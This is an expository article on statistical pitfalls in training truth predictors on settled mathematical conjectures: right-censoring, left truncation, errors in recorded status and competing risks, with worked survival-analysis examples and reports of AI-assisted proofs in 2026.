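# Censoring and selection bias when settled conjectures serve as truth labels

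## Conjectures, truth labels and the cases that have none

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposed before anyone could prove or refute it. Once mathematicians accept a proof or a refutation, which can take weeks or centuries, the conjecture is settled and has a truth label, true or false. Until then it is open. Researchers can use these labels to train a truth predictor, a model that estimates the probability that a mathematical statement is true. Nobody needs a prediction for a settled conjecture, so people would use the predictor on open ones, which may differ from the settled ones in ways that bear on whether they are true.

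The Riemann hypothesis had no truth label until November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes their declaration.

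Thousands of other conjectures still have no label. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open. *OEIS Open* (2026) draws on a corpus of 2,649 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,924 from roughly five months of new preprints, which gives some idea of how fast conjectures are published.

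### What a truth predictor learns from

Truth predictors already exist for one area of algebra. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple laws that a binary operation might obey, such as x∗y = y∗x, and asked, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs, whether the first law implies the second. The project answered every question and found that about 37% of the implications hold. During the project, its members also trained a small neural network on the text of the laws. It reached 99.7% accuracy on implications outside its training data, and 98.9% when trained on only 0.5% of the total.

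The network learned from the project's results as of 16 October 2024, when 362 of the hardest implications were still undecided and so could not be used for training or testing. Its 99.7% accuracy therefore applies only to implications the project had already decided. Even if the network had got all 362 wrong, its accuracy over the whole set would have dropped by less than 0.002 percentage points.

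In *An implication predictor*, Tao (2026) later used a coding agent to evolve a short program that returns probabilities for the same questions. The program is right about 98% of the time on random implications but does worse on a set he chose for being hard. Of the eight hard cases he posted, five received a probability above 0.6, and only two of those five are true. Eight cases are too few to measure the program's accuracy on hard implications, but they illustrate how a predictor can be excellent on average and poor on the cases where someone would want its help.

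A large share of conjectures have no truth label. A public database tracks the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems (2026) reported that it contained 1,221 problems as of 17 October 2026, of which 645 were open. Mathematicians had proved 336 of the others, disproved 139 and solved 101 in some other way, as can happen when a problem asks for a value rather than a yes or no. That leaves 475 true-or-false labels, 71% of them "true". The simplest truth predictor trained on these labels, using only the fact that Erdős posed a problem, would give every open problem a 0.71 probability of being true.

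Four variables describe such data. X is the set of features recorded for every conjecture, settled or open, such as field, age, logical form and citations. Y is the truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false. T is the resolution time, from the statement of the conjecture to its proof or refutation. R is 1 if the conjecture has been settled by today and 0 if it is still open. The table applies these variables to the Riemann hypothesis and to a 1974 conjecture of Robin Hartshorne in algebraic geometry, which *Formal Conjectures* lists as open.

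| | Riemann hypothesis on 19 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis now | Hartshorne's conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (some of it) | number theory, posed 1859 | number theory, posed 1859 | algebraic geometry, posed 1974 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | more than 167 years | 167 years | more than 52 years |
| Y | 1, though nobody had a proof | 1 | 0 or 1 |

R changed on November 20, but Y stayed the same. T also became known exactly. Until then it had been right-censored, meaning that only a lower bound was known.

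R looks like the easiest of the four to record, but it still requires decisions about which problems count as open and when a proof counts as accepted. The Erdős database has separate statuses for open problems that a finite computation could in principle prove or disprove, and Huschenbeth (2026) proposed counting these as open too. He also pointed to a problem that a finite check would decide but that the site displays as open, perhaps because the check is too large for any computer. Lean's maintainers took a day to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For its million-dollar prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains. A data set that followed the institute's rule would keep R at 0 for the hypothesis for some time yet.

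People and programs also get R wrong. Jenne and colleagues ran a second language model over 2,261 conjectures that a first had classified as open, and the second rejected 337. The snapshot date matters more than it used to. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, so a training set from August lacks many labels that one from December would have.

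Y has a different weakness, because it applies only to a conjecture's exact wording. When Jenne and colleagues gave language models a random 200 of their conjectures, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Some of the counterexamples were objects like the trivial group or a graph with a single vertex, which the conjecture's author had very likely meant to exclude. In such cases the literal statement is false but the intended one may well be true, and whoever builds the training set has to choose which one to label. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have so far corrected 291 Lean statements that did not match their intended meaning.

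Their collection also has a problem as training data, because every solved entry is now a true statement. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is no, the maintainers restate the entry as its negation so that a proof can go with it. A model trained on the current files would learn that everything is true unless someone first restored the original questions. Many of the 2,923 solved entries were never open conjectures in their own right. For example, the collection lists the question of whether Hadamard matrices (square arrays of 1s and −1s with mutually perpendicular rows) exist in every size 4k alongside the solved cases up to k = 166 and the open case k = 167.

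### What a probability means for a fixed fact

One objection to assigning probabilities to conjectures is that their truth isn't random. The Riemann hypothesis has the same truth value now as in 1859, so it is unclear what it would mean to give it a probability of 0.9, or how that number could be biased.

The probability describes the position of someone who has not done, or cannot do, the reasoning that would decide the matter. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, but a person with no time to compute it should put the probability that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory cannot represent it. The theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, every theorem would need probability 1 before anyone had proved it.

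In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) show that probabilities for fixed facts can obey exact rules. They treat the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and they require that no trader with limited computing time and limited tolerance for risk can earn unlimited profits against those prices. They also construct an algorithm that meets this requirement, though it is far too slow to be practical.

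Mathematicians already put probabilities on unverified results. Before anyone had finished checking Alpöge's code, James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 percent, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

The outcome of a single conjecture cannot show whether 0.9 was the right probability for it, but over many conjectures we can count how many were true. A predictor is calibrated on a population of conjectures if its probabilities match the frequencies there, so that about 70% of the statements to which it gives 70% are true. Bias is a gap between the average probability and the share of true statements. Both terms need a stated population. The crude Erdős predictor is calibrated by construction on the 475 problems it learned from. On the 645 open ones, it is calibrated only if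 about 456 are true (assuming all are yes-or-no questions), and the 475 labels do not contain that information.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) carried out such a count for a different kind of forecast. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability of success for each. An audit removed 13, some because the literature already contained an answer and others because the question had no clear meaning. The model's average probability on the remaining 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only 9. Its probabilities were still somewhat informative, since it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70. A forecaster can therefore rank conjectures reasonably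 well and still be badly calibrated on the same list. The sample is also unusual because the model chose problems it rated itself likely to settle, and the study has no data on how it would rate problems it considered hopeless.

Conjectures are harder to count when their truth values are linked. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a long list of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where all the statements in a block share the truth value of one unpredictable digit. A sensible reasoner gives each statement a 50% probability but looks badly miscalibrated at most points along the list, because the latest block outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. Mathematics has similar blocks. Many results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and one proof has now labelled them all at once. Even the nine successes in the geometric analysis study include a pair and a trio of closely linked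 problems.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that their algorithm's bias shrinks to zero, even on awkward lists of statements, provided that it receives the answers for earlier statements before it has to assess the next. Open conjectures do not meet this condition. A predictor that goes through the open Erdős problems gets answers only for those that somebody happens to settle, and not in random order. It gets no answer for an independent statement, which the accepted axioms neither prove nor refute.

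### When, and which way

A forecast about a conjecture can concern when someone will settle it or which way the answer will go, and the two are easy to confuse. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, separate them for the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They discuss two timing estimates, neither of which bears on whether P equals NP. In 2010, New Scientist used only 18 solved conjectures to forecast a roughly even chance of a resolution by 2024, while a simple model gives any open conjecture a 1% chance of resolution each year. On direction, they cite the computer scientist Ryan Williams, who gives an 80% probability that P and NP are different, without a date for the resolution.

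Forecasts of whether a conjecture is true can be much more accurate than forecasts of when it will be settled. Mathematicians had correctly assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nearly everyone was wrong about the timing of a proof. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that a panel of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of 2026. The success rates that Khaitan and colleagues measured likewise concern whether a conjecture is settled, since a proof and a counterexample count equally as a success. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on their test without being able to predict which of the 87 conjectures are true.

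A truth predictor predicts whether a conjecture will be proved or refuted. Its builder also has to consider timing, because a conjecture has a label only if it was resolved early enough to be in the data, which is what R records. Lipton and Regan ask, but do not answer, whether a conjecture takes longer to resolve if opinion about it is evenly divided. For a truth predictor, the connection that matters is between the resolution time T and the truth value Y.

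A model trained on settled conjectures estimates P(Y=1 | X, R=1), the share of true statements among settled conjectures with given features, but its user wants P(Y=1 | X, R=0), the share among open conjectures with the same features.

Suppose that 1,000 conjectures have identical recorded features, and that 600 are true and 400 are false. If mathematicians have settled 32% of each kind, the settled group contains 192 true and 128 false conjectures, so 60% are true, the same share as in the open group. A predictor trained on the settled cases would therefore assign the open ones the correct probability on average. If mathematicians have instead settled 20% of the true conjectures and 50% of the false ones, the settled group contains 120 true and 200 false, and the predictor assigns each open conjecture a 0.375 probability of being true. But 480 of the 680 open conjectures, or 71%, are true.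 If the two rates are swapped, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.79, while the share of open conjectures that are true is 0.48.

In all of these cases the predictor would pass the usual test, in which its builder compares its probabilities with the answers for labelled conjectures held out of training. Those conjectures are also settled, so the same percentage of them are true (37.5% or 79%) as in the training set.

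## Right-censoring and how long conjectures stay open

Whether a conjecture has a truth label today depends on when someone posed it and how long it takes to settle. A conjecture from 2020 that will take 30 years to settle and one from 1930 that will take 100 are both open now. A data set can record only their current ages, 6 and 96 years, so both resolution times are right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients still alive when a trial ends, and the methods they use for it, called survival analysis, also work for conjectures.

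Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, describe survival data with two functions. For conjectures, the survival function S(t) is the share still open at age t, and the hazard h(t) is the rate at which mathematicians settle those still open at that age. If 200 conjectures are open at age 40 and mathematicians settle four of them over the next year, the hazard at 40 is about 0.02 a year. Either function determines the other, because the hazard integrated from age 0 to t equals −log S(t). A constant hazard λ therefore gives S(t) = e^(−λt), which halves every 0.69/λ years.

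For a truth predictor, 1 − S(t) is the probability that a conjecture posed t years ago has a label by now. It doesn't distinguish proofs from refutations, which may come at different rates.

### A survival curve from five conjectures

Suppose that mathematicians settled three conjectures after 10, 30 and 60 years, and that two others are still open after 20 and 80 years. Discarding the open conjectures gives a median resolution time of 30 years. Treating them as if they were settled today also gives 30 years, the median of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80. Both methods underestimate how long conjectures take to settle.

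The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes each open conjecture up to the age at which it was last observed. At each age when a conjecture was settled, we count the conjectures still open and under observation just before that age (the risk set). We then multiply S, the estimated probability that a conjecture is still open, by the share of the risk set that stayed open. If d of the n conjectures in the risk set were settled at that age, then S(new) = S(old) × (1 − d/n).

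| Age at settlement | Risk set | Share that stayed open | Survival function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |

The conjecture that has been open for 20 years is in the risk set at age 10 but not at ages 30 or 60. The one that has been open for 80 years is in the risk set at all three ages. The median is the first age at which the curve is at or below one half. Here it is 60 years, twice the median of the settled cases alone. After age 60 the curve stays at 0.27, and the data contain no information about ages beyond 80.

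If the hazard is constant, the estimate is simpler. We divide the number of settlements by the total years of observation, 10 + 30 + 60 + 20 + 80 = 200, and get 3/200 = 0.015 a year, which corresponds to a median of 46 years. The difference from the Kaplan–Meier median of 60 is not surprising with five conjectures, because Kaplan–Meier makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard, so a single case can move its curve a long way.

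Kaplan–Meier assumes that censoring is uninformative. As Clark and colleagues explain, patients who drop out of a study must have the same prospects as those who remain, which would be false if they left because they were getting worse. In a snapshot of all conjectures on one date, a 20-year-old open conjecture is censored only because it is young. However, the estimator estimates its future from what happened to older conjectures between ages 20 and 60, decades ago. Those conjectures are a poor substitute if mathematicians now settle problems at a different pace.

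### Studies of resolution times

Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland's forecast in New Scientist, which gave even odds that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, ignored censoring. A reader correctly objected on the magazine's website that the method looked only at problems that people had solved. The bias is the same as in the five-conjecture example, where using only the settled cases halved the median. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, after 55 years, according to Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), though one missed even-odds forecast is weak evidence against any method.

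Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with open problems included. They took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and looked up the years each was stated and settled. They dropped 16 for lack of exact dates, which left 60 settled conjectures and 84 open ones as of January 2012. They then simulated histories of mathematics under four distributions of resolution times and compared them with the real record. A constant hazard of 0.01 a year, meaning an average wait of 100 years, fitted about as well as any of the alternatives. There were too few data to distinguish it from them, including the lognormal distribution, whose hazard first rises and then falls.

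For P versus NP, Hisano and Sornette put the probability of a solution by 2024 at 41%. That seems to be the probability that a problem posed in 1971 would be solved within its first 53 years, which is 1 − e^(−0.53) with a hazard of 0.01 a year. But P versus NP had already been open for 41 of those years when they wrote. Under a constant hazard the years already past make no difference, so the probability for the remaining 12 was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. They say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but even if the hazard had grown by 2% a year from 0.01 in 2012, the probability would have been only 13%.

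They concluded that the process was too non-stationary (its rates changed too much over time) and the data too sparse to infer anything meaningful about how long conjectures stay open.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a Kaplan–Meier analysis by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, or a hazard of 0.006 a year, fits the result closely. Hisano and Sornette's hazard of 0.01 corresponds to a half-life of 69 years. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but they aren't independent, because both lists come from Wikipedia and probably share many gaps. The longest time in the AI Impacts data, 750 years, also ended in a settlement, so the Kaplan–Meier curve drops to zero there, and the group left that point out of its fit.

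A constant hazard would make sense if many people made independent attempts, each with the same small chance of success, as Gwern suggests in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. A constant hazard would be odd if conjectures differed a great deal in difficulty. Suppose that half of all conjectures have a hazard of 0.05 per year and half have a hazard of 0.005. The average hazard starts at 0.0275. After 50 years, only 8% of the easier half are still open, against 78% of the harder half, and the average has fallen to about 0.009. The average falls because most of the easier conjectures have been settled, even though no individual conjecture has become harder.

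Laplace's rule of succession builds in a falling hazard of this kind. It treats every value of the unknown annual chance of success between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and after n years of failure it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. A ten-year-old conjecture therefore has an 8% chance of being settled in the coming year, and a hundred-year-old one has a 1% chance. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, Lipton and Regan reach nearly the same rule by assuming that someone hears of a conjecture at a random moment in its lifetime. It then has a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age. They point out that this contradicts a constant 1% annual chance of being settled for any conjecture older than 87 years. For example, a 100-year-old conjecture has a 67% chance of lasting 50 more years by their rule, but about 61% (0.99^50) at a constant 1% a year. They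 don't resolve the conflict, and Hisano and Sornette's data set doesn't either, because distributions with constant and changing hazards fitted it about equally well.

### Problems that enter a list late

The Riemann hypothesis was 141 years old when the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The list included only problems that were still open, so those 141 years contain no information about how quickly mathematicians settle problems like it. This selection effect, called left truncation, differs from right-censoring, which keeps a conjecture in the data but leaves its settlement date unknown. Left truncation removes short-lived conjectures entirely, and usually nobody knows how many.

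*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, warns that analysts often handle right-censoring correctly but overlook left truncation. The resulting error can be large. Suppose the true hazard is 0.01 per year and a list contains only conjectures that were still open 50 years after they were posed. Each takes another 100 years on average to settle. An analyst who counts from the date each was posed will find an average of 150 years and a hazard of 0.0067 per year, a third too low.

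The correction counts each conjecture in the risk set only from the age at which it entered the list. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* describes the same adjustment for patients who join a study some time after their diagnosis. In the five-conjecture example, suppose the one still open after 80 years entered the list at age 50. It no longer counts at ages 10 and 30, so the risk sets are 4, 2 and 2, and the curve falls to 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19. The median drops from 60 years to 30. The total observation time also falls by 50 years, which raises the constant-hazard estimate from 3/200 to 3/150, or 0.02 a year.

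For the Millennium problems, observation time should be counted from 2000. Grigori Perelman proved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in work from 2002 and 2003, and the other six were still open at the end of 2025. One problem was therefore settled in about 157 problem-years, a hazard of roughly 0.006 per year, which is close to the AI Impacts figure. Counting from the year each problem was first posed would have added 141 years for the Riemann hypothesis alone.

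This calculation needs entry dates, which many lists lack. In *Q* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviews whether AI has sped up discovery and counts the settled problems on several well-known lists. One of them, the Open Problems Project, has 78 problems in computational geometry. People have resolved 17 of these, including 13 by 2010. The pace appears to have slowed, but METR warns that nobody can compute a clean rate without knowing when each problem joined the list.

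Late entry also has to be unrelated to a problem's prospects of being settled. *Penalized regression for left‐truncated and right‐censored survival data* uses the example of cancer patients who become eligible for a cohort only after a genomic test. *Assessment of Temporal Selection Bias in Genomic Testing* found that the timing of such tests was associated with patients' risk of death. If doctors order a test because the cancer is progressing, patients entering the cohort are sicker than others who are equally far from diagnosis, and counting them only from entry won't fix that. Something similar could happen if a mathematician adds a problem to a list because a new technique has brought it within reach, or because experts have repeatedly failed to solve it.

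A conjecture can also get onto Wikipedia's list because its proof made it famous. It then enters the data when it is settled, with no earlier period in which it could have been observed as open. Bergal suspects that old conjectures are more likely to be remembered if they were solved, which would make the estimated hazard too high. But Hisano and Sornette think their list is missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, because only those that resisted serious attack or played some special role tend to become well known. That would make the estimated hazard too low, but nobody has measured either effect.

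A cleaner approach is to collect conjectures as they appear. OpenConjecture, a regularly updated data set introduced by dlscience (2026), began with 890 conjectures from papers posted between February 2 and March 17, 2026. These enter the risk set almost as soon as they are posted, so left truncation is no longer a concern. However, the oldest has been under observation for only about ten months, so the data don't yet cover anything beyond the first year. The kinds of conjectures being posted may also be changing. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers, to keep bots from scraping them.

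### Growth and a sudden change of pace

Mathematicians pose more conjectures than they used to. In Hisano and Sornette's data, the number grows by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. This growth makes conjectures seem quicker to settle even if mathematics is as difficult as before, because most conjectures are recent, and the recent ones that have been settled must have been settled quickly.

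Suppose the number of new conjectures has grown by 2% a year for a very long time and the hazard has always been 0.01 per year. The number of settled conjectures with resolution time t is then proportional to e^(−0.01t) × e^(−0.02t). The first factor is the true distribution of resolution times. The second appears because fewer conjectures are old enough to have taken t years as t increases. The average resolution time among settled conjectures is therefore 1/0.03, or about 33 years, while the true average is 100 years.

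Kaplan–Meier and the ratio of settlements to years of observation both account for open conjectures, because each open conjecture contributes all the years it has stayed open. Growth in the number of conjectures doesn't bias either method as long as the hazard at a given age stays the same from one decade to the next. Hisano and Sornette worried that the hazard changes, since the number of mathematicians has grown along with the number of conjectures. They found that the cumulative number of solutions grew by 3.5% a year, compared with 2% for conjectures. A rising hazard would produce that pattern, but so would a constant hazard while a stock of older open problems is still building up.

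The change in 2026 was much easier to see. On October 6, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of the 4,000 it was given, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports. The work took weeks, whereas mathematicians would have needed about ten years to settle 9% of a list at a hazard of 0.01. According to the blogger Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the results included 90 of the 500 problems that the website ProofAtlas had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Settling that many would have taken two decades at the old rate. However, OpenAI chose which problems to try and hasn't published the ones its model failed to solve.

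The Millennium problems offer a fairer test, because the list has been fixed since 2000. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If the six problems open at the start of 2026 were independent and each had a hazard of 0.01, the probability of two or more solutions that year would be about 0.15%, or one in 700. Laplace's rule gives each problem a probability of 1/27 for 2026, even if we count years only from 2000, which favours the rule. The probability of two or more solutions is then still only about 2%. The observed rate for 2026 is about 0.4 per problem-year, some 60 times the rate of 0.006 from 2000 to 2025. The 2026 rate is very uncertain because it rests on only two events, but luck alone could not plausibly explain the increase.

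A pooled estimate would largely conceal such a jump. Suppose that a data set contains 500 settlements in 50,000 conjecture-years up to the end of 2025, a hazard of 0.01 per year, and that mathematicians and machines settle 200 of the 1,000 remaining conjectures during 2026. The hazard for 2026 is about 0.22, but the pooled hazard for the whole period is 0.014, which is somewhat too high for the years before 2026 and far too low for 2026 itself.

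The remedy is to estimate the hazard separately for each calendar period, using the technique for left truncation. For an estimate of 2026 alone, every conjecture open on January 1 enters the risk set at the age it had that day, so a conjecture from 1976 is at risk only from age 50 to 51. The result describes how quickly conjectures of each age are being settled now, but it rests on a single year and can't show whether the pace will hold. The hazard could keep rising as models improve, or fall once the problems that suit current models are settled, for the same reason that it fell in the example with an easy and a hard half.

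Forecasters also had trouble predicting how long conjectures would stay open. As late as August, METR had found only three problems from its fixed lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. Zvi recounts that one week before the Riemann proof, forecasters expected a solution in 2035. After the proof, the probability on prediction markets that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. A 50% probability over the remaining 13 months or so corresponds to a hazard of about 0.6 a year. Zvi thought that the market had overreacted, but that 5% had been too low.

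### Errors in the recorded status

All of these estimates assume that the recorded status of each conjecture is correct. On the Erdős problems website, "open" has often meant only that nobody had found a solution in the literature. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 to look for existing solutions to every problem listed as open. They found published solutions to ten.

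Some of these solutions had been hard to find. Problem 1043 appeared in a 1958 paper with 15 others. Christian Pommerenke solved it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems. The remark relied on an earlier paper of his in German, and the review of his 1961 paper in the standard index of mathematical literature did not mention the solution. The solution to problem 515 is a special case of a theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Until 2025, a data set built from the website would have recorded problem 1043 as still open, up to 67 years after it was published, although it was solved after three.

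One such mistake can greatly distort estimates from a small sample. In the five-conjecture example, suppose the conjecture listed as open after 80 years was actually settled after three. The survival curve then falls to 0.80 at age 3, 0.60 at age 10, 0.30 at age 30 and zero at age 60. The median drops from 60 years to 30, and the constant-hazard estimate more than doubles, from 0.015 to 4/123, or 0.033.

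In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had gone through 700 Erdős problems labelled open and found old solutions to nine of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A month earlier, two young enthusiasts had announced that an AI model had solved problem 333, but learned within hours that Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper. These counts are lower limits, since a search can miss a paper. People now also post unsuccessful searches on the website, which Sawhney and Sellke regard as a soft certificate that a problem really is open.

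The date on which a status changes is just as unreliable. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from open to solved on the site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because someone had rediscovered or verified an old proof. Treating the date of the change as the date of settlement would therefore overstate how much was newly proved in that period. METR used the publication year of the cited solution instead, but still described its series as very weak evidence because the site's founder, Thomas Bloom, had warned against using the citations that way.

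Many problems also don't fit a simple choice between open and settled. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of difficult Erdős problems, describes problem 741, whose first part depends on what "density" means. An AI agent disproved it under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. The website marks the problem as solved. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) lists 243 entries as open with some subcases solved and 238 as simply open. Whoever prepares the data must decide whether a partial answer ends a conjecture's time in the risk set, and should apply the same rule to old and new cases.

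Mathematicians can also err in the other direction by accepting a proof that later fails, which can put a wrong truth label in the data. David Hilbert asked in 1900 whether differential equations of a certain type always exist with prescribed behaviour around their singular points. Josip Plemelj published a proof in 1908 that they do, and mathematicians long considered the problem solved. In 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample. A data set compiled in 1950 would have listed the statement as true and settled after eight years, but it is false and was settled after 89.

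The Jacobian conjecture, about when a map given by polynomials can be reversed, had a similar history. According to a mathematician whom Gwern quotes, its two-variable version was considered a theorem from 1939 until the 1960s, when a counterexample to the method used in all the known proofs made it an open problem again. In 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the conjecture itself in three or more dimensions. The two-variable version remains undecided.

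Gwern's collection of such cases suggests that failed proofs of true statements are much more common than accepted proofs of false ones. For example, when German editors prepared Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting the mistakes, and all but one of the papers could be repaired without major changes to the theorems. The evidence is anecdotal, but the pattern is hard to attribute to what people happen to notice, because a single counterexample can expose a false theorem, while a bad proof of a true one is harder to detect. If the pattern holds, most failed proofs leave the truth label correct but make the resolution time too short.

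The AI results of 2026 have added many cases of both kinds of uncertainty. The website Left to Solve, where volunteers put their AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. Each had passed a check in Lean, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems and others were already known. Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, only 127 came with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, and all three were from the part without Lean proofs.

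## Proof and refutation as competing outcomes

A survival curve for conjectures does not distinguish proofs from refutations, but predicting truth requires that distinction. If a conjecture has been open for 50 years, its resolution time is censored but known to be more than 50 years, while its truth value is missing entirely.

An open conjecture's censored time can be evidence about its truth value only if mathematicians settle true and false conjectures at different rates. If they refute false ones faster than they prove true ones, a conjecture that has stayed open for 50 years is more likely to be true than a new one.

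### Two groups instead of a race

Medical researchers call data with several possible outcomes competing risks. A cancer patient, for example, may relapse or die from the treatment. In the traditional model, each patient has one time at which the disease would return and another at which the treatment would kill them, and doctors observe only the earlier. The later time is hypothetical, as *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out, and nobody can test whether the two times are independent.

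This picture doesn't fit conjectures because, leaving aside accepted proofs that later fail, a conjecture's truth value rules out one of the two outcomes. A true conjecture, for example, has no refutation time, even a hypothetical one. The population is a mixture of true and false conjectures, each group with its own survival function, and we don't know which group an open conjecture belongs to.

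Larson and Dinse (1985) developed a model with this structure in *A Mixture Model for the Regression Analysis of Competing Risks Data* and applied it to a heart transplant study. The model's first part gives the probability of each outcome, and its second gives the time to each outcome, given that it occurs. For conjectures, the first part is π, the share that are true, and the second consists of S₁(t) and S₀(t), the survival functions of true and false conjectures.

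*Smooth semi‐nonparametric (SNP) estimation of the cumulative incidence function* (Nguyen Duc and Wolbers, 2017) raises two objections to such models. The first is that they condition on the future, because they describe the survival of "patients who will eventually relapse" before anyone has relapsed. This is awkward in medicine but harmless here, since a conjecture is true or false from the start. The second is that the data determine the outcome probabilities poorly if follow-up is short compared with the time events take. This is serious for conjectures, whose estimated half-lives are around a century.

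Open conjectures still contribute to the estimates. If f₁ and f₀ are the densities of resolution times in the two groups, a conjecture proved at age t contributes πf₁(t) to the likelihood, a refuted one contributes (1 − π)f₀(t), and an open one contributes πS₁(t) + (1 − π)S₀(t). Larson and Dinse maximise the likelihood with an EM algorithm. Applied to conjectures, the algorithm repeatedly divides each open conjecture into a true fraction and a false fraction using the current estimates, then re-estimates all the parameters from the divided data.

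### Counting refutations as censored proofs

The cumulative incidence of proofs at age t is the share of all conjectures that mathematicians have proved by that age, P(T ≤ t, Y = 1). In the mixture it equals π(1 − S₁(t)), and the cumulative incidence of refutations equals (1 − π)(1 − S₀(t)). These two shares and the share still open add up to 1.

Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures in the same year, 700 true and 300 false. They prove the true ones at a hazard of 0.01 a year and refute the false ones at a hazard of 0.03. After 50 years they have proved 700 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 275 and refuted 300 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) ≈ 233, which leaves 492 open.

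An analyst interested only in proofs might treat every refutation as censoring, as if people had stopped watching the conjecture, and draw a Kaplan–Meier curve for the time to proof. The last column of the table shows this method's estimate of the share of conjectures proved.

| Age | Proved | Refuted | Open | Proved, if refutations count as censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 23% | 49% | 33% |
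| 100 | 44% | 29% | 27% | 57% |
| 150 | 54% | 30% | 16% | 74% |

The method gives a 74% chance of a proof by age 150, although only 70% of the conjectures are true. If the curve continued, it would eventually imply a proof of every conjecture, including the 300 false ones.

Kaplan–Meier requires uninformative censoring, but a refuted conjecture can never be proved, while one that is still open might be. Treating refutations as censoring therefore inflates the estimated probability of proof. In medicine, *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the inflated figure as the probability of the event in an ideal world where the other events don't exist. That interpretation doesn't work for conjectures, because false conjectures would still have no proofs in a world without refutations. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* recommends always reporting the cumulative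 incidence of every competing outcome, which for conjectures means reporting it for both proofs and refutations.

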